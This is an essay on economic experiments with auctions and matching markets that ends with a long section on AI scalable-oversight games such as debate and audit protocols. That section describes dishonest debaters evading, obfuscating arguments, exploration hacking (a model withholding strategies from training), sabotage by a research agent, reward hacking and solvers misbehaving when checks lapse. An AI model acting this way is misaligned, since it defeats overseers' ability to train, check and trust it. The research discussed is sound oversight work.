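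This comparison leaves out the fact that a bid of $10 would also have won at $1. To see that, a bidder has to take the possible rival bids one at a time and compare his own two bids against each. Li's main theorem is about people who can't do this. Suppose Left pays $4 or $2 and Right pays $3 or $1, depending on which of two options an opponent chooses. If the first option leads to $4 for Left and $3 for Right, and the second to $2 for Left and $1 for Right, then Left is dominant. If the first leads to $4 for Left and $1 for Right, and the second to $2 for Left and $3 for Right, it isn't. Someone who knows only which payoffs can follow each choice can't tell these games apart. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game that such a person could confuse with the real one. For instance, he could confuse a second-price auction with a third-price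 auction, where it can be better to bid above one's value.

A second theorem concerns trust in the auctioneer. An auctioneer who has seen a sealed bid of $10 can invent a rival bid of $9.99, so a bidder who suspects this has reason to bid less. In a clock auction the auctioneer can also invent rivals, but he doesn't know when the real bidder will quit, and the bidder's best plan is still to stay in until the price reaches $10. Li showed that obviously strategy-proof rules are the only ones that work even if each participant can hold the organiser only to promises he could personally catch the organiser breaking.

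Li tested the definition on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. He compared a sealed auction with an ascending one, then compared less familiar versions of the two in which the winner also had to beat the second-highest bidder by a secret random amount. In a third task, players with different priorities divided up four money prizes, either by taking turns picking or by submitting ranked lists. Standard theory predicts no mistakes in any of these games. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value for the auctions, and the share of games that ended in the wrong allocation for the prizes.

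| | Not obvious, rounds 1–5 | Obvious, rounds 1–5 | Not obvious, rounds 6–10 | Obvious, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | $8.04 | $3.19 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with random amount | $3.99 | $1.83 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Choosing prizes | 43% | 8% | 29% | 7% |

These errors are large compared with the roughly $4 that the winner of a standard auction should expect to earn. Subjects had difficulty even listing four sums of money in order of size, and their most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. When 404 other subjects played the prize game once for stakes twelve times as high, 40% of the games with lists went wrong, compared with 8% of the games in which people took turns.

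The results are also hard to explain with the models of limited reasoning and error that fitted other games. A level-k player has mistaken beliefs about others, but a dominant strategy is a best reply to any belief, so only a level-0 player should fail to play it. Li's simulations of quantal response equilibrium suggested larger errors in ascending auctions than in sealed-bid ones, but he observed the opposite.

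But Li's auctions differed from each other in several ways. Economists in Berlin repeated them with three intermediate formats. In one, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock carry them out. Their decision was no more obvious in Li's sense than in an ordinary sealed auction, but after the first few rounds, adding the clock accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed to ascending auctions. Letting subjects decide while the clock ran, which is what makes the strategy obvious, accounted for only 12% of the improvement, which was not statistically significant. Most of the rest came from showing how many rivals were still bidding. Li's definition may therefore have identified the better auction largely for the wrong reason. However, the Berlin experiment did not include the prize game, and in the first round of the standard auctions, before anyone had seen results,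 the formats with an obvious strategy did better.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Vickrey assumed that bidders know what the item is worth to them, but oil companies bidding for an offshore lease do not. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, and each has only its own geologists' estimate of how much is there.

Suppose a lease is worth $100 and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $12 too low to $12 too high. Every company's estimate is right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win. With *n* bidders, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of

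12 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

which is $7.20 for four bidders and $9 for seven. If every company bids $8 less than its estimate, the winner makes 80 cents on average when there are four bidders and loses $1 when there are seven. Economists call the losses of bidders who fail to allow for this the winner's curse.

Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued in 1971 that the winner's curse explained the poor returns on American offshore leases. Many economists were sceptical, because this implied that companies kept making the same expensive mistake. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, explains why field data could not settle the matter. Companies lost money on average on early leases that attracted seven or more bidders. But most leases attracted fewer than six, so companies might have allowed for the curse correctly and not expected so many rivals.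 An oil company also has an interest in telling its competitors that everyone bids too much.

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter knows the true value of the item being sold. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The students were beginners who weren't told the results between auctions, and a few extreme bids strongly affected the average winning bid.

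Kagel and Levin therefore ran longer series of auctions in which the highest bidder paid what he had bid. They told subjects how far off an estimate could be, and after each auction they revealed the true value and everyone's bids and estimates. They first published the results in 1986. The figures for beginners come from a later experiment with the same design.

| | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction |
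|---|---|---|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

About 41% of the beginners went bankrupt. Bidders with some experience made money in small groups but lost money in large ones, because they bid higher when they had more rivals. They had apparently learned how much to shade their bids in a particular situation without understanding why. Managers from the construction industry, who bid for contracts for a living, also suffered from the winner's curse in the laboratory.

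This also mattered to sellers. In equilibrium, a seller can expect to earn more by publishing information about the item's value, such as a geological survey, because bidders with low estimates then bid more and the others raise their bids in response. Kagel and Levin announced the lowest estimate in some auctions. Revenue rose in small groups, as predicted, but fell where the winner's curse was strong, because bidders learned from the announcement that they had been too optimistic. A government that published a survey on the basis of this theory could therefore have lost revenue.

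### Selling the airwaves

Organisations with practical problems had been turning to experimenters since the 1970s. Caltech, the California Institute of Technology, traces some of its early work to public television stations, which had to choose about 30 programmes from more than 100. Later experiments dealt with sharing time on NASA's Deep Space Network and trading pollution permits.

The best-known customer was the US Federal Communications Commission, which Congress authorised in 1993 to auction radio licences. These licences are hard to sell because the value of one to a bidder can depend on whether it also wins another. Suppose a telephone company values two neighbouring licences at $10 million together but only $2 million each on its own, while two local firms would pay $4 million for one each. The telephone company should get both, since the local firms would pay only $8 million in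 total. But if the government sells the licences one after the other, the company has to pay over $4 million for the first without knowing what the second will cost. If someone then outbids it for the second, it is left with a licence worth only $2 million to it.

Vickrey's auction can be extended to many licences so that honest bidding remains a dominant strategy. But Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow told the Commission in 1993 that even PhD students had trouble understanding the description. They added that nobody could be confident of an efficient result if bidders didn't understand what they would pay. This was a reasonable worry, given how people bid in the simplest second-price auctions.

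Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling all the licences at the same time in rounds of rising bids. Bidding on every licence would stay open until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them, so bidders could watch all the prices and switch between licences. An activity rule reduced the future bidding rights of anyone who held back. Nobody could calculate from theory how people would bid under such complicated rules, and officials doubted whether the auction was workable.

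At Caltech, Charles Plott tested auctions of this kind for Pacific Telesis, one of the telephone companies that wanted licences. John Ledyard, David Porter and Antonio Rangel later reported more than 130 laboratory auctions. Because the experimenters had assigned the values, they could calculate how much of the possible gain each set of rules achieved. Selling the items one at a time worked about as well as selling them simultaneously when bidders did not need to coordinate, but simultaneous auctions did better when they did. When items were worth much more in combination, letting people bid on packages worked best. Package bidding also removes the telephone company's risk in the example.

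The Commission chose the simultaneous auction, and the experiments helped convince officials that ordinary bidders could cope with it. Caltech's experimenters also tested the Commission's software by having people bid with it. The Commission left out package bidding, which would have made the auction more complicated. Its first sale, in July 1994, took 47 rounds and raised $617 million for ten nationwide paging licences. The sale showed that the auction could work outside the laboratory, but not that the licences had gone to the companies that valued them most, because nobody outside the companies knew those values.

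### Matching doctors to hospitals

Some markets have trouble with timing rather than prices. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, describes how employers in certain professions make offers earlier each year and demand an answer before applicants know whether they will get a better one. By the 1960s, hospitals in several regions of Britain were hiring medical students this way. The regions responded with central schemes in which doctors and hospitals ranked each other and a fixed procedure used the rankings to assign jobs.

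Newcastle's procedure multiplied the doctor's ranking of the hospital by the hospital's ranking of the doctor, and made the matches with the lowest products first. Suppose a doctor ranks City Hospital second and City ranks him fourth, for a product of 8. He ranks a rural hospital fifth, but it ranks him first, so the product is 5 and he goes there. City gets its seventh choice, a doctor who ranked it first, for a product of 7. City and the first doctor would both have preferred to be matched with each other. They could have arranged this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, but such agreements would make the scheme largely unnecessary.

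Economists call an assignment stable if it leaves no such pair. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, always produces a stable assignment. Hospitals make offers to their favourite candidates, and each doctor holds on to the best offer so far and rejects the rest. Rejected hospitals then make offers to the next candidates on their lists, and acceptances become final only when the offers stop.

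Roth studied eight of the British schemes. The two that produced stable assignments both survived, while four of the other six collapsed. This suggests that stability helps a scheme survive, but eight cases is a small sample, and the cities differed in other ways.

In 2000 Kagel and Roth published an experiment on the same question. Six "firms" and six "workers" could earn about $15 from a good partner and about $5 from a poor one. They could match in any of three stages, but matching in the first cost each $2 and matching in the second cost each $1. A firm could make only one offer per stage, so waiting was risky, and many people matched early despite the cost. After ten markets, Kagel and Roth introduced a central matching scheme in the last stage, using deferred acceptance for some groups and Newcastle's procedure for others. Early matching declined under deferred acceptance but continued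 under Newcastle's procedure.

The groups differed only in the procedure, so differences between cities could not explain this result. The experiment also let Kagel and Roth watch how individuals adjusted to the new scheme, which the British records did not show. But it could not explain why unstable schemes survived in Cambridge and at the London Hospital. Roth suspected that social pressure in such small communities kept people from arranging matches outside the scheme.

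### Does behaviour carry over?

Customers also had to rely on parallelism, Smith's assumption that laboratory results hold outside the laboratory when conditions are similar. Smith wrote in 1980 that only comparisons between environments could show how far a result generalizes.

In 2007 Steven Levitt and John List gave reasons to expect that some results would not. They wrote a person's utility from an action *a* as

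*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *W* is the value of the money he gets and *M* is how good or bad he feels about his choice. The stakes are *v*, *n* stands for social norms and *s* for how closely others are watching. In a laboratory a researcher records every choice, so *s* is high, and the sums are small, so *W* varies little between actions. People should therefore look more generous there than they are elsewhere. Levitt and List added that context matters and that the people who take part in experiments may differ from those who take part in a given market.

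Their main evidence was List's experiment with dealers in sports cards. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a real card show, dealers who did not expect to see the buyer again mostly gave no better cards for higher offers.

Colin Camerer replied that List's data showed the contrast less clearly than List claimed, and that studies designed to match laboratory and field closely rarely found large differences. Armin Falk and James Heckman argued that field data also come from particular people in particular circumstances, so they are not automatically more general. Niederle makes a similar point about field experiments. She would study Austrian alpine farmers to learn how those farmers behave, but to test a mechanism she prefers students adding up numbers, because a reader who knows nothing about alpine farmers can't tell what else might have affected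 the result.

Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest compared results and also looked for the cause of a difference between them. Recreational fishermen at a private pond did not cooperate, even though the group would have earned more by catching fewer fish. By varying one feature at a time, the researchers ruled out the type of people and the laboratory setting as explanations and found that the activity itself mattered. This fits Levitt and List's point about context better than their point about scrutiny.

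The doubts about scrutiny and morals also matter less for auctions, where bidding less is not usually more moral. A more serious problem is that people bring habits from other markets into the laboratory. Rodney Garratt, Mark Walker and John Wooders invited regular eBay traders to a second-price auction with assigned values. Only 21% of their bids were within five cents of their value, about the same share as among students. But 41% of their bids were too low, compared with 6% in Kagel and Levin's experiment. People who had sold on eBay underbid the most, presumably because they were used to buying only what they could resell at a profit. In another experiment, professional wool buyers earned less than students because they ignored ways in which the laboratory market differed from their own. Using professionals does not guarantee that an experiment resembles their own market.

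Some results carry over to decisions with much higher stakes. Alex Rees-Jones found evidence that American medical students misreport their preferences in the national residency match, even though honesty is a dominant strategy for them. These are among the most important choices of their careers, so small prizes were probably not the only reason Li's subjects made mistakes.

Economists can also use laboratory data to check the methods they use in the field. They often estimate what bidders were willing to pay by assuming that the bids follow equilibrium theory, and they usually can't check the estimates. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu applied such methods to bids from an experiment in which the bidders' true values were known. After excluding the highest 5% of bids, they could not statistically distinguish the estimates from a model with risk-averse bidders from the true values.

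### What the customers changed

When an experiment contradicts a theory, researchers can argue for years about which auxiliary assumption failed. The Federal Communications Commission did not have to settle such arguments, because it only needed to know whether one set of rules worked better than another with the same bidders. That comparison can be useful even when nobody fully understands the cause of the difference. Customers also made experimenters study details that theorists had left out, such as software and what bidders see on the screen. The Berlin experiment suggests that some of these details matter more than the strategic differences theorists had concentrated on.

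The drawback is that a customer who only wants a good auction can choose the ascending format without finding out why it works better. It took 30 years for anyone to separate, on a large scale, the effects of the clock, the timing of decisions and the information about rivals. Without knowing which of these matters, a designer can't say whether a new format will have the same advantage. Customers may also stand to gain from a particular result. Pacific Telesis paid for experiments on an auction in which it planned to bid, and other companies hired their own economists. The Commission could at least hear competing advice, and Plott's laboratory methods were public enough for his critics to repeat them.

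## 2018 to 2026: AI debate and other oversight games are put to the test

Auction designers look for rules under which bidders do best by revealing what they know, and people who train AI systems want something similar. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their answers. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but once the answers are too hard to check, the training rewards whatever looks right. Researchers call the search for a better training signal "scalable oversight". Several of their proposals are games, and since 2018 they have proved theorems about these games and tried them out.

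### A game in which honesty should win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best known of these games in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

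In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can decide on this last point alone, without comparing everything about the two places. A debater who drops a line of argument loses, so each debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. If both sides choose their strongest moves, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can learn which Go player is better by watching one game and counting the score.

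Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. Suppose the judge can only make quick checks, meaning checks whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single system gives an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have a proof the judge can check quickly. One example is whether a very large sudoku has a solution. In a two-move debate, Alice needs a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. If the number of moves can grow with the question's length, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding the best move in any board game with a reasonable limit on its length, and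 most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. Alice says there are 78,498, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number. Alice therefore does best to give the right total at the start, if Bob can tell which half contains the error.

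The theorem assumes optimal play by systems with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. They based their hopes for real systems on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hoped, both debaters are honest in every Nash equilibrium, and training can come close to one through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself. The first hope is about the game and the second is about learning, so they need different tests. Debate at least avoids the main difficulty with repeated games, where theory allows almost any outcome. It is a two-player zero-sum game, so each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

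### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues first tested the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The honest debater got credit for a picture only if it could beat all nine wrong digits. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

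| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar need not name a digit | Honest wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit himself accounted for more than two thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. As in the Berlin auctions, much of the effect came from a detail of the rules. Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

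The debaters, however, chose each move by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, without any training, and the researchers assigned the honest and dishonest roles. The results support the claim that honesty has an advantage when both sides play well, at least in this game, but they can't show that a system would learn to be honest. The debaters also had to pick real pixels, even if misleading ones, whereas a debater who uses words can make things up.

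### Debates about ice cubes

In the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI replaced the machines with people, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Debaters who understood physics played the role of superhuman systems, and judges who did not understand it played the role of their overseers. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued as well as possible for a wrong one.

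The team had planned to have many online workers judge each debate, and to compare their judgements with those of people who had seen no debate or only one explanation. It dropped this plan, partly because the debates failed even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Instead it set a target of more than 90% correct judgements after at most ten minutes of reading. It then ran debates, looked for tricks that let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to stop them. This is a sensible way to improve the rules quickly, but without the comparisons the team could not say how much debate helped.

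The first trick was evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and steered the judge away from their weak points. The team responded by splitting debates into rounds, each about a single claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity, by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of his opponent as he was when he made a statement. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. (Copying is easy with AI systems. With people, the team approximated it by putting two on each side.)

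The payoffs also needed fixing. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the judge prefers whoever turned out to be closer, a debater who says 99.99% beats an honest one who says 98% whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe replacing the simple win with a score based on the logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the honest debater averages −0.098 and the exaggerator −0.184. Like Vickrey's auction, this rule makes honest reporting the best strategy.

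### Errors nobody can find

The team could not fix the next problem, which Barnes and Christiano published in 2020 as the "obfuscated arguments problem". A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. He picks a subclaim that would be true if his answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and supports his answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough steps he has probably relied on several false claims, and the honest debater knows the argument must contain a mistake but can't find it.

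Large composite numbers are a simple example. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them, and no known method can find the factors of a suitably chosen large number in reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, arguing that there are no factors in either the lower or the upper part of the range. Splitting the range settled the count of primes, but here the honest debater doesn't know which part to attack. If he guesses wrong, he faces the same problem at the next split.

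Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and honest arguments looked much the same. Some honest arguments already had around 30 parts with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single part to favour the honest side.

This undermines the theorem as well as the experiments. Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters can do only quick computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class of problems called MA, in which a judge limited to quick computations, but allowed to use random numbers, checks a written proof. The judge could do nearly as much without a debate, so in theory nearly all the gain from NP to PSPACE came from giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano still thought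 that debate could help people check arguments too long to understand unaided, as long as the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training.

### Paying for the other side's errors

Theorists then looked for rules that work for debaters with limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a zero-sum game in which the honest side can win with an efficient strategy even if the dishonest side has much more computing power. But debaters must write out the complete argument. A system defending a large program, for instance, would have to document every piece in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

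Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to following a single path but gave the players different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, states a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice then breaks her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. She says whether his earlier probability was too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim for the next round. In each round Alice receives, and Bob loses,

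weight × *a* × (*outcome* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability and *a* is 1 if she called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim comes out true when a random draw from Bob's new probabilities settles the subclaims. In the last round a human judgement settles it instead. Alice therefore earns money by finding out where Bob contradicts himself or the judge.

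Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob has to attack one, and nine times out of ten he attacks a true one and loses. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his original view that Alice's answer is false, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain before weighting is zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities leave out.

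Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can hardly tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. But the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that Alice can split into a few parts at a time.

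The protocol's other limitation is that it needs arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if ten of the 40 turn out to be flawed. If those ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being flawed, yet the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof where all *q* steps must hold, *ρ* is *q*, because the chances of separate errors can add up. When every available argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects the answer even if it is true. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but a protocol that rejected most true answers would not be very useful.

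Stability also determines how much an honest answer is worth. The weights grow by a factor of *ρ* from one round to the next, until they reach 1 in the last. This allows an honest Alice to recover what she lost earlier to a lying Bob. But it also means that the theorem guarantees her an average payoff of only

1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1)

where *d* is the depth of the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096, while a mistake by Bob in the last round can be worth nearly 1. If Bob's probabilities are accurate, 1/4,096 is all that Alice gains by answering correctly. Harrison objected to auction experiments because mistakes cost the subjects so little, and his objection seems to apply here. Multiplying all the payoffs would not help, because the ratio between them would stay the same.

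Proofs need checking too. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, which three of Brown-Cohen's co-authors found and fixed. Theorists are still changing the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes an "instance-optimal" protocol, roughly one that is as efficient as possible for each question.

### Does a debate help the judge?

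In most experiments with language models, researchers tell existing models, without further training, to argue for different answers, and measure how often a judge, usually a weaker model, picks the right one. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers compare debate with.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong. The debaters and consultants had information that the judge lacked. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. With stronger judges, accuracy under debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

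Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. The judge's accuracy then rose in debates and fell in consultancies. Samuelson recommended testing this sort of comparative statics, and a poor prompt or an easy set of questions would not explain why accuracy moved in opposite directions. However, Khan and colleagues note that earlier training on human feedback had already made models better at arguing for correct answers, so some of honesty's advantage may have come from that training and not from the rules of debate.

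A consultant can also talk a judge out of an answer the judge would have got right alone, so beating consultancy doesn't show that debate helps. A better comparison is with a judge who gets no help. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did better with either debate or consultancy than alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, made the same comparison on a wider range of tasks. Debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, except on tasks where debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. But when the models chose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to accept a wrong one in debate than in consultancy.

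Giving debaters a text hidden from the judge may be a poor substitute for debaters who reason better than the judge, which is the case debate is meant to handle. Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge because debaters who reason better than people did not yet exist. But a debater who knows more can settle a dispute by quoting a line from the text, while one who only reasons better has nothing to quote and must get the judge to follow the reasoning.

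More recent experiments have found that debate helps human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate, so that debate would not get credit for answers they already knew. Debate helped people correct themselves, especially those who had been less confident. It made no comparable difference for weaker AI judges in most settings, and sometimes lowered their accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about weak judges, so the effect seems to depend on the judge and the task.

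### Does training find the equilibrium?

Even if a debate between honest, capable systems always convinced the judge, developers would still need a training process that produces such systems. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show. Most of these researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one they sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it.

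The first of their four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy in any way. They divide this into three parts. First, some pair of systems with realistic computing power must be able to play such an equilibrium, which a theorem could show. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater. Developers can look for this by checking whether rewards have stopped rising. Third, the local equilibrium must also be a global one.

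The evidence for the third part is weak. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can efficiently solve games of this kind when the payoffs fit in a table, but nobody can write out a table for all possible debates. Training instead adjusts a network's weights in small steps and may get stuck before it reaches a solution. A system might also engage in "exploration hacking", avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to keep from people. Experimenters rarely have to worry that human subjects will play badly to stop rewards from changing their preferences. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method, and they call this a major gap.

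One of their ideas nearly turns the definition of equilibrium into an experiment. Developers would stop training Alice and continue to train Bob against her. If her reward fell a lot, she had not been playing her best strategy. If it stayed about the same, that would be some evidence that she had, but only if Bob's training would have found any weaknesses she had.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe what they believe is the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages often run to several thousand words. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same model, which had one billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was tiny by current standards. The prover broke the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, and much stronger commercial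 models judged them.

The estimator's reward for each subclaim was

−(*y* − *p*)²

where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 if the stronger models called the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. Someone who always says 50% therefore scores −0.25. The prover earned rewards for picking subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator changed in every round and the prover in every fifth, so the prover changed only about 20 times.

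Neither improved reliably. The estimator's scores jumped around, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly moved away from that of the untrained model. Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, with similar results. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimates stayed close to 50%. (In a comparison without training, some estimators seemed to score perfectly, but only because they had failed to give a valid probability.)

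Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because the game's incentives do not turn into something this kind of training can learn, and that the models converged to degenerate strategies. But if the prover barely changed, it didn't converge to anything, and they say that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of where training on this game would lead. Students playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas often needed dozens of games before their behaviour resembled what the theory predicts, so 20 changes may have been too few.

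The experiment also did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a prover that can answer all its own subclaims and has a stable way of breaking down the question, but these provers often produced incoherent subclaims. Guan and Hou found that the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. They also changed the game, which was originally zero-sum, by making the estimator's goal to match the stronger models' verdicts. Larger models gave similar results, which is weak evidence that size is not the only explanation, but eight billion parameters is still small, and all the models had the same noisy rewards. The protocol, the training and the models therefore all remain possible causes, though the models and the rewards seem the most likely.

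A few more experiments could narrow down the cause of the failure. If the same models learned a simpler game under the same training, the training method would be a less likely cause. Guan and Hou suggest checking the verdicts first, then training the estimator alone, then training a prover against a fixed estimator. Johnson and his colleagues also held one side fixed when they had people bargain with a computer that followed a known strategy. If a capable prover with reliable rewards still failed against a fixed estimator, there would be more reason to think the protocol was the problem.

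Training on debate has worked better elsewhere. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, when an AI judge supplied the rewards, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The tasks had answers that a computer could check. The paper leaves open whether the method works at a larger scale or on tasks without such answers, where developers would need it most. The result also does not show that the debaters had reached an equilibrium, since training could reduce reward hacking before they reached one.

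Some theorists now think the original results answered the wrong question. Those results show that a judge can certify an answer once someone has found it, but not that a model can learn to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Economists made a similar change when they added models of learning to a theory that had mainly described equilibria.

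### When the auditor stops looking

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies another oversight game, based on the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. In the game, a solver answers a question and an auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. The solver gets an extra benefit *T* from a bad answer, because standard training may have rewarded answers that merely sound right, but loses *F* if a check catches it. The auditor gains *c* for catching a bad answer, loses *k* for every check, and loses a further *f* if the checked answer was good.

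If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would stop checking to save the cost, and the solver would then do better to misbehave. If the solver always misbehaved, the auditor would always check. So under ordinary conditions the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player keeps the other indifferent:

share of good answers = (*c* − *k*) / (*c* + *f*)

share of answers checked = *T* / *F*

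With *c* = 1, *k* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.6, half the answers are good. With *T* = 1 and *F* = 4, the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. Doubling the penalty *F* to 8 halves the share checked, but half the answers are still good. By the same logic, raising one player's payoff in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game should have changed only the other player's behaviour, but people did not play that way. Trained models may not either, and varying *F* would be a simple way to find out.

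Agarwal and colleagues did not expect training to settle at this equilibrium, which is generally unstable because the solver and the auditor keep reacting to each other. They therefore let the rewards change during training. Both players were versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test that it predicted the program would fail. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results on new problems.

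They call wrong programs "hallucinations". On problems kept out of training, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's responses with changing rewards. The share ended at 59.8% with the best fixed reward, so the share with changing rewards was 52% lower. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share was 56.8% with changing rewards, 32% lower than the 84.0% with a simple fixed reward.

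These percentages count all problems, including those the solver declined to answer, so a solver could reach zero by never answering. But the programs this solver submitted were also right more often. On LiveCodeBench, however, it declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall than the solver with the simple fixed reward. It also did worse there than the original model on the scale Agarwal and colleagues had chosen to represent what an overseer wants. They attribute this to the change in the type of problem and suggest adjusting the scale.

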